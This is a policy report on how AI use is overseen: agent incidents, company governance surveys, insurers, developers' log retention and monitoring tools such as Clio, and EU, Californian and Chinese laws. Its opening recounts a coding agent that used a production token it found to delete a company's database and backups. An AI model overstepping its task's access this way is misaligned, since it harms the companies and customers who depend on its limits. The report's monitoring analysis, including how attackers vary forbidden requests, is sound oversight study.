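A similar deletion in April 2026 affected PocketOS, a startup that makes software for car rental businesses. PocketOS used Cursor's coding agent, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The agent was working in a staging environment, a copy of the software for testing, according to the AI Incident Database's *Railway API*. On a developer's machine, it found an access token, or digital key, that also worked on the live system, and used it to delete the database and its backups at Railway, PocketOS's cloud provider.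 The deletion took nine seconds and caused a 30-hour outage, according to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026).

PocketOS's founder, Jeremy Crane, published a long account of what had gone wrong (Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*). On Railway's blog, Abdelwahab explains that customers who deleted data through its website had 48 hours to undo the deletion, but deletions through its API took effect immediately. Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) announced on 1 May, a week after the deletion, that the 48-hour delay now covered the API too. Railway also recovered PocketOS's data and began reassessing how narrowly its tokens could limit access, Tom's Hardware reports. The OECD's entry, dated 27 April, lists "significant data loss" even though the data was recovered, so an incident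 record written within days can overstate the lasting harm.

Four companies contributed to this incident. Anthropic supplied the model, Cursor the agent, PocketOS the machine where the agent found the token, and Railway the API that deleted everything at once. Railway's deletion delay now protects its customers from other companies' agents, faulty scripts and careless employees, but it doesn't stop an agent from copying or changing data. Fewer than half of the organisations in IBM's study reported securing the credentials that machines and agents use in AI work.

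Both deletions happened because one agent had permission to do far more than its task required, and neither required a large number of users. If more companies used agents, there would be more opportunities for such mistakes, but a company can reduce the risk by limiting permissions as its use of AI grows.

### Policies, responsible staff and budgets

Among British businesses that used AI, were adopting it or were considering it, 24% had security practices for its risks, 38% planned to introduce them within a year, and 31% had no such plans. Businesses using, adopting or considering AI made up 31% of all British businesses, so about 7% of all British businesses had such practices. Even if all of that 7% already used AI, they would make up about 35% of businesses using it.

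IBM's study suggests that precautions became less common in 2026 even as incidents involving AI became more common.

| Share of breached organisations | 2025 study | 2026 study |
|---|---|---|
| Finished AI policy | 37% | 32% |
| Strict approval before using new AI | 45% | 38% |
| Training on AI risks | 36% | 30% |
| Regular audits for unapproved AI | 34% | 29% |
| Red-teaming | 22% | 25% |

The share of organisations with no AI policy also fell, from 41% to 35%, while the share drafting one rose from 22% to 33%. Some organisations may have started writing policies because of AI's growth, but the samples differ, so it is impossible to tell whether any particular organisation changed.

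McKinsey's results look much better. The share of organisations without a policy on responsible AI fell from 24% to 11%, and the share where no department had main responsibility for AI governance fell from 9% to 5%. Dedicated AI governance staff had that responsibility in 17% of organisations, up from 14%. McKinsey questioned people who work on AI governance or investment, so it probably reached more organisations that had already assigned someone to AI governance. In a World Economic Forum survey of 804 executives and other security leaders, nearly twice as many respondents as a year earlier had a process for checking the security of AI tools, according to AB magazine (2026).

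The choice of sample can greatly change a survey's result. Gallagher, an insurance broker, surveyed 200 British business leaders and found that 49% had introduced AI, compared with 21% in the official survey. QBE found that 75% of British businesses feared risks from their suppliers' AI but only 28% audited for them. The 28% may be too high for typical businesses, since only 15% in the official survey reviewed cyber risks of any kind from their immediate suppliers.

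An inventory of AI systems would show a company what it needs to monitor, but surveys more often cover broader lists. In the official survey, 29% of British businesses and 70% of large ones had a list of their critical assets. Such a list might include the customer database but leave out a chatbot that can read it.

Large companies expect to spend far more on responsible AI than small ones, though not necessarily a larger share of their revenue. In McKinsey's survey, 41% of organisations with at least $30 billion in revenue expected to spend $25 million or more, while most with less than $1 billion expected to spend under $5 million. But $25 million is less than 0.1% of $30 billion, and a company with $500 million in revenue would spend 0.2% of it if it spent $1 million. These budgets also cover staff, lawyers and technical systems, so they don't show how much goes to monitoring.

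### Insurers

An insurer that expects to pay for AI failures has a reason to require its customers to oversee their AI. But many insurers seem to be refusing to cover them instead. *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reports that AI exclusions are spreading through general and professional liability policies. If a shop's chatbot gives a customer dangerous advice, the shop might have to pay the claim itself.

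*Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that other policies don't mention AI, which could lead to disputes over whether they cover it. Erin Kenneally says in *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover* (Hinton, 2026) that most companies haven't bought AI-specific policies. Her company aims to give insurers evidence for pricing AI risk, so she would benefit if they decided they needed better evidence. These trade press reports don't establish what share of policies exclude AI.

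*Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) connects insurers' interest in exclusions to the spread of AI through business. One possible reason is that many customers rely on the same models. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 firms, each with a 1% chance of a $1 million claim in a year. If the claims are independent, the insurer can expect to pay about $100 million and will rarely pay more than $130 million. If all the firms use one model, with a 1% chance of a serious fault that leads every firm to claim, the average is the same, but a year with that fault costs the insurer $10 billion.

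An exclusion may make managers more careful, but it doesn't require a company to monitor anything. New kinds of cover could create more direct demand for monitoring. Harbor, a startup in San Francisco, plans to monitor every AI agent a company runs, block harmful actions and insure the remaining risk, according to Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026). Harbor raised $10 million in October 2026, though investors' expectations don't establish how many companies will buy the cover.

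Cyber security shows how demand for AI oversight might develop, since insurers and customers can ask for safeguards before any law requires them. One British charity told the official survey's interviewers that insurance would be "prohibitively expensive" without Cyber Essentials, a government-backed security certificate. The share of large British businesses that required suppliers to hold some security certificate or standard rose from 21% to 41% in a year.

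### Size, sector and past incidents

The official British survey shows that large businesses are more likely both to use AI and to have people and plans for dealing with cyber risks.

| Share of British businesses, late 2025 | All | Medium (50–249 employees) | Large (250 or more) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Have adopted some AI tools | 21% | 39% | 45% |
| Have a board member responsible for cyber security | 31% | 52% | 68% |
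| Review immediate suppliers' cyber risks | 15% | 30% | 48% |
| Have a formal incident response plan | 25% | 57% | 76% |
| Identified a breach or attack in the past year | 43% | 65% | 69% |

Large businesses were six percentage points more likely than medium ones to have adopted AI, but 19 points more likely to have an incident response plan. Size therefore seems to matter for reasons other than AI adoption. A company with 2,000 employees may have a security department, while the owner of a ten-person firm handles security alongside other work. However, such plans cover cyber security in general rather than AI specifically, and the survey's measure of AI adoption doesn't distinguish a firm with one chatbot from a firm with hundreds of agents.

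Differences between sectors suggest that past incidents don't fully explain why some businesses have more board oversight of cyber security. In the past year, 44% of finance and insurance businesses and 45% of construction businesses had identified a breach or attack. Yet 54% of finance and insurance businesses had a board member responsible for cyber security, compared with 24% in construction. Finance firms hold money and sensitive records, so they might take more care even without regulation.

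Regulators have required oversight in finance for years. In 2011, US regulators issued guidance telling banks to keep an inventory of the models they used and have independent staff check them. Since January 2025, an EU law on digital resilience has required financial firms to keep a register of their technology contracts and report major incidents. In health care, US privacy rules require hospitals to assess risks to electronic patient records. These duties depend on the type of business and apply regardless of how much AI it uses. A bank that adopts a chatbot may already have staff whose job includes checking it.

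McKinsey found the most developed AI oversight in financial services and in technology, media and telecoms. Technology companies generally face less supervision than banks, but they are among the heaviest users of agents. That heavy use may explain their oversight, but so may the fact that they employ more people who understand the risks. When McKinsey asked which rules influenced organisations' decisions about responsible AI, 60% chose the EU's data protection law and 43% its AI Act, while 12% said no rules had influenced them.

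Past incidents prompt some action. In the official survey, 61% of British businesses that had identified a breach or attack did something to prevent another, most often by changing staff training or procedures. More than half of the organisations in IBM's study planned to invest in AI security and governance tools after their breach. But they may not have followed through, and IBM had no comparison group of organisations without a breach.

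IBM also reports that 85% of breached organisations planned to spend more on security in response to the most advanced AI models. Emerging Europe found that this figure covers only the roughly 356 organisations that answered a follow-up survey and were aware of the new threats, so it would be about 300 organisations, or half of the original 602. Their plans are evidence for the rival explanation based on capability, since they were responding to what new models could do rather than to their own use of AI.

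The best support for the idea that wider use drives oversight comes from another McKinsey survey, of 1,719 people in May and June 2026. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports that "high performers" used AI in more parts of their business and worked to reduce more AI risks. But this group had only 92 members, and McKinsey defined it by the profit and value they attributed to AI. Good management could explain the profits, the wider use and the precautions. Company size could also matter, since 40% of respondents at companies with at least $1 billion in revenue reported using agents widely in at least one part of the business, compared with 22% at smaller ones. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to compare companies of the same size in the same sector, and check whether those that expanded their use of AI went on to hire more people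 to oversee it.

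## Who can monitor what in consumer and business use

How a request reaches the model largely determines which conversations and actions people who oversee AI can see and check. Developers set out the rules in contracts, privacy policies and technical documentation. These documents are good evidence of what a company is allowed to keep and read, but not of what its staff do in practice. For example, a policy may let staff review flagged conversations without stating how many they review, and a retention period of "up to 30 days" is only a maximum.

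### One request, four routes

Suppose a manager at a haulage company pastes a driver's sick notes into Claude without his knowledge and asks whether the company can dismiss him. Her question and Claude's answer could be the same across four different ways of accessing Claude, but different people could see them.

If the driver uses a personal account, Anthropic stores the chat. If she deletes it, the company removes it within 30 days, according to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* If she lets Anthropic use her chats to improve Claude, it may also keep a version without identifying details for up to five years. If a classifier flags the chat for breaking the rules, Anthropic may keep the chat for up to two years and the classifier's scores for up to seven. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes how a small number of authorised staff can read flagged conversations.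 Anthropic can close the account, but it doesn't know how long she has been ill. Her employer may know that, but can't see the chat.

An account that the haulage company administers gives the employer much more control. Anthropic still keeps deleted and flagged chats for the same periods, according to its *How long do you store my organization's data?* But *Configure custom data retention controls for Enterprise plans* explains that the owners of an Enterprise account can decide how long Claude keeps conversations. The company can also retrieve some records through a separate interface for compliance staff. Anthropic's *API and data retention* gives a default retention period of six years for transcripts of certain sessions on employees' own machines. A colleague in human resources could find the question about the driver, ask the manager about it and withdraw her access.

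On the third route, the manager types her question into the company's personnel software, which sends it to Claude through the API. Anthropic normally deletes the question and answer within 30 days. It knows which customer sent the request, but not necessarily which employee typed it. The software's operator can keep its own log and block the manager individually. Anthropic's main sanction is to suspend the customer, which would cut off every employee who uses the software.

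The personnel software could instead reach Claude through Amazon Bedrock, a service where Amazon's cloud business, AWS, sells access to several developers' models. With Claude Opus 4.8, AWS keeps neither the question nor the answer, according to AWS's *Data retention*. With the more capable Claude Fable 5.2, AWS keeps both for up to 30 days and may review them. Anthropic, which trained both models, doesn't see the sick notes with either one. AWS can suspend the haulage company's access.

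These arrangements can change quickly. When Claude Fable 5 appeared in June 2026, Bedrock customers had to agree to share their data with Anthropic, according to InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026). AWS no longer shares this data. For the same model on Google's cloud, Google tells customers that they must enable sharing with Anthropic, but Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* states that the data stays in Google's cloud. One of these pages may be out of date.

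The cloud company that sells a model doesn't always hold the content. When a business buys Claude through Microsoft Foundry, Anthropic processes the prompts and answers while Microsoft handles identity and billing, according to Microsoft's support forum, Microsoft Q&A. A business that knows only that it bought the model from Microsoft could easily ask the wrong company for the logs.

### Standard retention for businesses

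The standard terms for business customers are fairly similar. The entry for Azure, Microsoft's cloud, comes from a Microsoft moderator's answer in *Azure OpenAI Data Retention Privacy 2025* (Singh, 2025).

| Service | What the company may keep to detect abuse | Who can avoid this |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's API | Prompts and answers, up to 30 days | Customers that OpenAI approves |
| Anthropic's API | Prompts and answers, up to 30 days | Customers with a zero-retention agreement |
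| Google's ordinary models on Google Cloud | Suspicious prompts, up to 90 days | Customers with a Google Cloud Master Agreement |
| OpenAI's models on Azure | Prompts and answers, up to 30 days | Customers that Microsoft approves |

Bargaining power affects who gets an exemption. Google's staff may read the flagged prompts of a small firm that accepts its online terms, while a customer with a Master Agreement is exempt by default. On Azure, getting an exemption typically requires a managed account, according to an answer on Microsoft Q&A. Exempting large customers may be sensible because they are more likely to have their own security staff, but they can also do more damage if those staff miss something.

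Microsoft acknowledges that its abuse detection may be less accurate for customers exempt from human review. Exemptions are also incomplete. OpenAI scans images for child sexual abuse material even for exempt customers and keeps suspected images for staff to check. Anthropic may keep flagged content for up to two years despite a zero-retention agreement.

The same model can also leave different records depending on where customers access it. OpenAI's flagship models on Google Cloud produce a 30-day log of every prompt and answer unless OpenAI approves an exemption, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention*. An exemption on OpenAI's own API doesn't carry over to Google Cloud. On Bedrock, AWS keeps only the traffic that a classifier flags, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*. An investigator looking into the same misuse could therefore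 find every prompt and answer on Google Cloud but only the flagged traffic on Bedrock.

### Zero data retention and the most capable models

Under zero data retention, the developer doesn't store a customer's prompts and answers once it has replied. Classifiers can still check each request as it arrives, but the developer can't compare requests later, which is the only way to detect some attacks. For example, an attacker can send hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request, hoping one gets through.

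Anthropic gave this kind of attack as a reason for ending zero retention on its most capable models by default. Since 9 June 2026 it has required 30-day retention for "Covered Models", which it designates when they cross capability thresholds, according to Anthropic's *Covered Models*. By November the list had six models, all versions of Claude Fable or Claude Mythos. A three-person firm had to accept the rule to use Fable, while a bank with 50,000 employees could keep zero retention on older models. The rule is therefore strong evidence for the rival explanation, that capability drives demand for monitoring.

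Business customers then pushed for the developer to have less access to their data. Many could accept the safety argument, but their confidentiality duties made it hard to let another company hold that data. On 19 August, OpenAI announced that it would keep offering zero retention on its frontier models, which Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted with Anthropic's policy. Anthropic developed its own alternative with more than 100 customers, including several of the largest American banks.

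OpenAI's Private Safety Processing system stores the content on infrastructure the customer controls. Automated tools look for patterns across related requests and send OpenAI only the category and severity of a suspected problem, according to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). OpenAI can act on that signal, but its staff can't read the conversation unless the customer chooses to share it. The company is also developing a version in which it stores the content but the customer holds the encryption keys.

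Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards system can also keep the logs in the customer's own cloud account. According to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, software searches the logs for signs of cyberattacks, biological weapons work and stolen passwords, and sends any flags to the customer's staff. Anthropic planned to introduce the system in phases from autumn 2026. In the meantime, eligible customers can use Fable with zero retention, an option that ends on 31 December for Bedrock.

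Sending flags to the customer should work well when the customer is the victim. If a thief uses a bank's stolen password to run a cyberattack through Claude, the bank will want to stop it. It works badly if the owner of a small company is planning the attack, because the alert may go to him. OpenAI's signal avoids this problem, but a vaccine laboratory and a would-be poisoner might both produce a severe alert about biology, and OpenAI couldn't compare their messages to tell them apart. If the laboratory refuses to share its messages, OpenAI has to guess whether it is hiding something or honouring a confidentiality agreement.

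"Zero retention" now also covers quite different arrangements. Under both new systems, a log can exist for weeks, but the developer's staff can't read it. Google similarly keeps prompts and answers from its "Frontier Models" inside the customer's cloud environment for up to 30 days. It says this is consistent with zero retention for customers with Master Agreements, because nobody at Google has a contractual right to review the logs. "Frontier Models" include Gemini 4 Neon, released on 18 November, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*.

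OpenAI's promise of zero retention is also conditional. The company may withdraw it from a particular customer for a particular model, with written notice. Its staff may then read content that classifiers flag if OpenAI considers this necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks.

Even a 30-day log may be too short for some incidents. OpenAI discovered the Medicare breach almost eight weeks after it happened, by searching old records of its own agents. If a customer's agent had committed a similar breach without triggering a flag, a developer with a 30-day limit would have deleted its record more than three weeks before anyone looked. Keeping logs longer would help such investigations, but it would expose more medical notes, contracts and passwords to theft.

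As businesses move from single questions to agents, they may leave more records with developers even if their contracts don't change, because an agent that works for hours has to save its progress. Anthropic's hosted agents fall outside its zero-retention agreements, and Anthropic keeps their transcripts until the customer deletes them. OpenAI's API for agents has similar terms.

### Finding patterns without reading conversations

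Anthropic introduced Clio in 2024 to learn from millions of conversations without having staff read them. A language model first summarises each conversation, leaving out personal details. Software turns each summary into numbers that represent its meaning and groups summaries with similar numbers. Another model gives each group a title and a short description. Clio discards groups with too few accounts or conversations, and a final model removes descriptions that still contain private information. Analysts see only the remaining groups, arranged from broad subjects to narrow ones.

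Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on 19,476 invented conversations whose subjects they already knew. It placed them in the right categories 94% of the time, compared with 5% for random guessing. Processing 100,000 conversations cost about $49, so a billion would cost roughly $490,000 at the same price. But a developer could keep using a sample of a million however popular its chatbot became, so this kind of monitoring doesn't have to grow with use, unlike a classifier that checks every message.

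Clio is good at finding behavior that many accounts share. It revealed a network of automated accounts that asked Claude for search-engine keywords on one topic. No single conversation broke the rules, but together they showed coordinated abuse, and Anthropic removed the accounts. Clio also found people reselling access to Claude, and accounts that used the same complicated prompt to produce sexual role-play.

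Clio can also reveal mistakes by other monitoring tools. Anthropic's classifiers had wrongly flagged requests for help with CVs, probably because CVs contain so much personal information. They had also wrongly flagged combat statistics for Dungeons & Dragons characters and missed many translations of explicit material. Clio found these errors by comparing how often the classifiers flagged each group of conversations with how concerning another model rated that group. The comparison is only as reliable as the second model, but it lets developers look for missed cases without reading conversations at random.

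Unlike the research version, the safety version of Clio keeps small groups and lets authorised staff trace results back to individual accounts, as Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?* confirms. Anthropic could have described the spam network without that link, but needed it to close the network. The research version protects privacy better, though not perfectly. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) extracted private details from invented medical chats in a local copy of the system.

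Rare harms are the most important gap in what Clio can detect. If Clio analyses a million conversations and discards groups of fewer than 50, a problem that occurs once in 10,000 conversations would appear about 100 times and could form a group, but one that occurs once in 100,000 would appear about ten times and be discarded. Removing the minimum size helps only a little, because a single conversation about a planned attack may end up in a large group about crime fiction. Clio also has no data on what people do after they close the chat or what they ask another company's model.

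Anthropic later renamed the tool Anthropic Insights and let three outside research groups use it in 2026. Each group designed a study of about 250,000 conversations and received only totals. Anthropic found that badly worded questions could put conversations in misleading categories, and that these errors were hard to catch because nobody could check the original conversations. When the studies revealed groups of users breaking its rules, the company passed the totals to its safety team.

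According to Anthropic's appendix to the pilot, the outside studies covered consumer accounts but no Team, Enterprise or API customers. The 2024 research also excluded them. The best public evidence about how people use Claude therefore leaves out most of the use that businesses pay for. Anthropic also runs Clio on some API traffic for safety, but not on traffic from trusted organisations with zero retention.

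### How the needs differ

| | Consumer use | Business use |
|---|---|---|
| People most at risk | Users, especially children and people in distress, and anyone they threaten | Customers, employees, applicants and others whose information or cases the business handles |
| Main dangers | Self-harm, dependence on the chatbot, planned violence | Leaks of confidential data, wrong decisions, agents that damage company systems |
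| Supervisor | Usually nobody, or a parent | A manager or administrator |
| Main holder of the logs | The developer | Often the deployer, sometimes with the developer or a cloud company |
| What to monitor | Conversations over days or weeks | Access rights, agents' actions and the results of decisions |
| Possible response | Crisis support, an alert to a parent, a ban or a police referral | Withdrawing access, restoring data or correcting a decision |

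In consumer use, the warning signs are often in the conversations themselves. A user who writes to a chatbot every night for three months may be becoming dependent on it, even if no single message breaks a rule. The developer may be the only organisation with the whole record, and it can respond automatically. In October 2025, for example, OpenAI described how ChatGPT sends messages that show acute distress to models better suited to handling them.

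Business harms can leave no sign in the text. A rejection letter looks the same whether the applicant was unsuitable or the model misread her qualifications. Someone would have to compare hundreds of decisions with the applicants' records to notice the error. Developers also cannot fix excessive file access, the weakness that made EchoLeak dangerous, by reading conversations.

### Whether businesses need less oversight from developers

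Businesses have a good case for reviewing their employees' conversations themselves. A hospital's staff know whether a question about lethal doses came from a pharmacist or a visitor. Regulated companies told Anthropic that strict rules govern who may see legal advice or drug-safety reports, and that they already have trained staff who are allowed to see them. A reviewer at the AI developer would know less about the case and could breach confidentiality by reading the conversation.

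Companies can also sanction individual employees by withdrawing their access, retraining them or dismissing them, whereas a developer may have to choose between suspending a whole company and doing nothing. AWS's contract terms hold customers responsible for what their own users enter and generate on Bedrock, and deployers may have legal duties as well.

The people at greatest risk may have no contract with the model's developer or the business using it. Suppose 20 recruiters use a model to screen 40,000 job applicants, 10,000 of whom are qualified, and the model wrongly rejects 2% of the qualified ones. Then 200 people lose a chance at a job because of software they never chose to use. The developer counts only the 20 recruiters as users, and the employer may see no problem because it still has 9,800 qualified applicants to choose from and rejected applicants rarely learn why.

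No single business can see what happens at the others. If a fault produced one serious error a month at each of 1,000 companies, each company might treat its case as a one-off. Anyone with all the logs would see 1,000 similar errors, but with zero retention, nobody has all the logs. The new safeguards from OpenAI and Anthropic wouldn't necessarily fill this gap for errors such as mistaken rejections, because they are mainly for detecting misuse and agents that exceed their authority.

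A contract can also make a company responsible for supervision that it doesn't carry out. A three-person company with an API key is responsible for its users, but it may have nobody who checks the logs. Most organisations in IBM's study didn't regularly check for unapproved AI either.

The case for less oversight by developers is therefore convincing when oversight means reading employees' conversations, but much weaker when it means finding faults in the model. A developer could leave the logs with its customers and still require them to report serious errors, with personal details removed. It would then learn about the 1,000 similar failures without seeing any sick notes. Some companies would under-report to avoid embarrassment or lawsuits, so the developer would still need to do its own tests of the model on decisions like these.

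### Personal accounts at work and apps built on an API

Employees who use a personal account for work put their employer's confidential data under consumer terms, often because they have no convenient approved tool, as CX Today's *OpenAI Wants Enterprises to Trust Its Frontier Models With Sensitive Customer Data* points out. The employer can't log this use or withdraw access. It also can't rely on zero data retention, because OpenAI has never offered it on ChatGPT's Free, Go, Plus or Pro plans, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*.

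These conversations can have serious consequences for other people. A Stanford University group, one of the outside groups in Anthropic's pilot, found that over half of the conversations it studied, all from consumer accounts, involved people handing Claude tasks that affect others or are hard to undo. The haulage manager's question would fit this description, and no administrator would know she had asked it.

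An employer can solve part of the problem by providing company accounts, but this moves the privacy risk to its employees. A worker who asks a chatbot about pregnancy or a job offer from a competitor may not want her employer to have the transcript. If she expects her manager to read it, she may go back to her personal account.

The rules can differ between two uses of the same program, even if they look identical on screen. A programmer who uses Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, through a personal plan is under consumer terms. If he switches to an API key from an employer with a zero-retention agreement, the agent can work on the same files without Anthropic storing its conversations, unless he uses a Covered Model or a feature that needs storage.

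Business use of an API can lead to consumer harms when the business builds a consumer app. If a company builds a companion app on OpenAI's API and two million people use it, many of them teenagers, OpenAI still has only one customer, the company. ChatGPT's parental controls apply to ChatGPT accounts, so the company would have to build its own. If OpenAI has approved the company for zero retention, the company is also responsible for ensuring that its users follow OpenAI's rules.

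The app's maker may know a teenager's age and have a year of her conversations, while OpenAI's classifiers process only the text that the app sends with each request. If the maker doesn't look for signs of a crisis, perhaps nobody else can. OpenAI could suspend the whole app, but that would suddenly cut off two million people, including those who had come to depend on it. If the maker identified individual users to OpenAI, without their names, OpenAI could respond more narrowly. Anthropic already lets API customers create profiles of their own users that contain no prompts or answers, which could help Anthropic distinguish one dangerous user from everyone else on an app.

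## Laws that tie oversight to reach, capability or incidents

Contracts leave much of AI monitoring to negotiation, whereas a law can impose the same duty on every company it covers. Reaching a certain number of users or level of capability may trigger that duty, as may a serious incident.

These triggers are imperfect evidence of what legislators fear. A legislature might choose a user threshold because a number is easy to write into a statute, even if a scandal prompted the law. The choice is still informative because it affects which duties apply to a company with few users and a very capable model.

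### ChatGPT as a very large search engine

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), a 2022 law on online services, applies its strictest duties only to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. On 31 August 2026 the European Commission placed ChatGPT in this group as a "very large online search engine", according to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. ChatGPT was the first generative AI service among the 28 services the Commission has designated, according to Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU*.

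The Commission cited the services' reach to justify the decision. Its executive vice-president, Henna Virkkunen, said the extra scrutiny was in line with the services' "large impact on our citizens and society", according to Euronews' *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (2026).

By January 2027, OpenAI must assess the systemic risks of its service, including the spread of illegal content and harm to children, mental well-being and elections, and take steps to reduce them. *ChatGPT, Roblox Face Tough EU Rules. Implementation Is the Hard Part* (Olaizola Rosenblat, 2026) lists further duties, including a yearly independent audit by an auditor OpenAI chooses, a public archive of advertisements and two reports a year on content moderation. OpenAI can be fined up to 6% of its global annual revenue if it breaks the rules.

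OpenAI must also give approved researchers access to internal data, which could supply some of the missing denominators. A researcher might ask for figures that no outsider previously had a legal right to get from OpenAI, such as how many conversations in each country show signs of suicidal intent and how many of those the company's detection system misses. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) explains that researchers can request data both to study systemic risks and to judge whether OpenAI's countermeasures are adequate.

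### The delay between crossing the threshold and the first duty

The DSA requires search engines to publish every six months their average number of monthly EU users. OpenAI's count includes only people who use ChatGPT's web search. The first two figures below come from The Decoder's *ChatGPT Search reaches approximately 41 million monthly users in the EU*, the third from Agence Europe's *With its 120 million monthly users, ChatGPT could be included in platforms*, the fourth from Vermeulen and Lemoine, and the last from OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)*.

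| Period ending | Average monthly EU users of ChatGPT search | Share of the 45 million threshold |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | 11.2 million | 25% |
| March 2025 | 41.3 million | 92% |
| September 2025 | 120.4 million | 268% |
| March 2026 | 159.1 million | 354% |
| September 2026 | 185.6 million | 412% |

If ChatGPT search's six-month average of EU users rose steadily between March and September 2025, it passed the DSA's threshold of 45 million in April 2025. The heavier duties begin about 21 months after that. By September 2026, ChatGPT search had more than four times the threshold number of EU users, but OpenAI still had no duty under the DSA to assess the service's systemic risks.

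Part of the delay comes from the counting method, since the public learned that ChatGPT had crossed the threshold only when OpenAI published its figure on 22 October 2025. The Commission then took 313 days to decide, and the law gave OpenAI another four months to prepare. The Commission had meant to finish in the first quarter of 2026, according to Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a Very Large Online Platform*. But Brandstätter (2026), in *OpenAI user growth revives questions over classification under EU digital law*, reported in late April that the Commission was still assessing whether ChatGPT qualified.

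During those 313 days, the Commission had to decide whether a chatbot counts as a search engine, a question legislators had not faced when they wrote the DSA, before ChatGPT existed. The number of users was never in doubt. Now that the Commission has decided, a later chatbot might move through the process faster.

The public may have to wait much longer to see results. The first platforms the Commission designated, in April 2023, published their initial risk assessments only in late 2024. At the same pace, OpenAI would publish its own in the spring of 2028. However, OpenAI has had some duties since 2024 under the DSA's lighter rules for all search engines.

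### Whether the duties extend to ordinary chat

Under the DSA, a search engine lets people search "in principle, all websites" and returns results in any format. ChatGPT fits this definition when it searches the web, but it doesn't search any website when it answers from what it learned in training.

The difference could matter a great deal during an election. *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform* (Stan, 2026), drawing on Politico's reporting, says that a request for the names of local candidates should now fall under the DSA, but a conversation about whom to vote for may not. A user could easily move from one to the other without noticing.

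Lorente and Gardhouse (2026), in *Between search and platform*, make the broadest case for including ordinary chat. They would count all ChatGPT users towards the threshold, because people use both ordinary chat and search to find information, and research suggests that a language model stores some facts in a way that resembles a search engine's index. But they acknowledge that a model's knowledge can't be traced to particular sources, whereas an index leads to pages that a reader can check. The DSA's definition of a search engine's users also refers to "indexed" information, which makes their reading harder to defend.

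Vermeulen and Lemoine suggest a narrower argument. OpenAI must assess risks from its search engine and from "related systems", and the chat function might be one of these. This seems more promising, since a model could flatter users or misjudge a crisis whether or not it has just searched the web. However, they consider the question open, and point out that the Commission designated Snapchat for its social network and not for its private messages.

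If the narrow reading is right, the DSA would miss much of the harm associated with wide use in OpenAI's own records. Lorente and Gardhouse cite a 2025 estimate that ChatGPT searched the web for 46% of queries, so more than half would fall outside the DSA. For example, ChatGPT doesn't need to search the web to reply to someone who tells it every night that he is lonely. A group of EU lawmakers asked about such gaps in December 2025 (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU lawmakers quiz commission over ChatGPT designation under platform rulebook*).

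A software update could also move the boundary. Olaizola Rosenblat explains that users no longer have to select a search mode, because ChatGPT decides when a question needs the web. If OpenAI made ChatGPT search less often, fewer conversations would fall under the narrow reading, even if people used it as much as before.

The Commission could have called ChatGPT a platform instead, the category for social networks and marketplaces. Lorente and Gardhouse see a basis for this in custom GPTs, versions of the chatbot that users can build and share publicly. But Stan warns that because platform law generally protects companies from liability for material their users upload, applying it to a chatbot could imply that the model's answers are somebody else's content. The legal scholar Joan Barata doubted that ChatGPT fitted any of the DSA's main categories, according to Tech Policy Press' *EU Weighs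 Regulating OpenAI's ChatGPT Under the DSA*. OpenAI has not contested the Commission's description of ChatGPT as a search engine.

### Lower thresholds in California and China

California's AI Transparency Act (SB 942) sets a much lower user threshold. It covers generative AI systems available in the state with more than a million monthly visitors or users. Their makers must offer a free tool for detecting the images, video and audio the systems produce, and must build markings into that content. The legislature later postponed the law's start from January to August 2026.

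In December 2025, China's internet regulator published draft rules for chatbots that imitate human personalities and emotional relationships. A company would have to carry out a safety assessment once its service had a million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. Other events, such as launching a new human-like feature, would also require an assessment, so a service could need one before reaching either threshold.

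The EU's threshold is 450 times as high as the lower of the two Chinese ones. Regulators have not agreed on a number of users at which a chatbot becomes dangerous. The differences seem to reflect judgements about costs and products. Marking images costs much less than a full audit, so California can require it of smaller companies. China's draft covered chatbots designed to form emotional bonds, and 100,000 users of those might already include many vulnerable people.

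### Capability and reach in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act places its heaviest duties for general-purpose AI on models with "systemic risk". According to the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model falls into this class if it has "high impact capabilities", which the law presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. This main presumption does not depend on how many people use the model.

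Developers can estimate that number by multiplying a model's parameters (its adjustable internal numbers) by the tokens in its training data and then by six. By this rule of thumb, a model with 100 billion parameters reaches 10²⁵ after training on about 17 trillion tokens. The total doesn't depend on how many people use the finished model.

A developer can contest the presumption, but it must base its case on the model's capabilities, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). Having few customers would not be enough. The duties can also begin before anyone outside the company has used the model, because a developer must alert the European Commission once it knows that a model in development belongs to the most advanced group.

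artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 111* treats computing power as one approximation of a model's capability, not as a danger in itself, and expects the threshold to be adjusted as training methods and chips improve. Without such adjustments, a developer that learns to train an equally capable model with a tenth of the computation could fall below the threshold. Computing power therefore has the same basic weakness as user numbers, since it is a convenient substitute for what legislators want to know.

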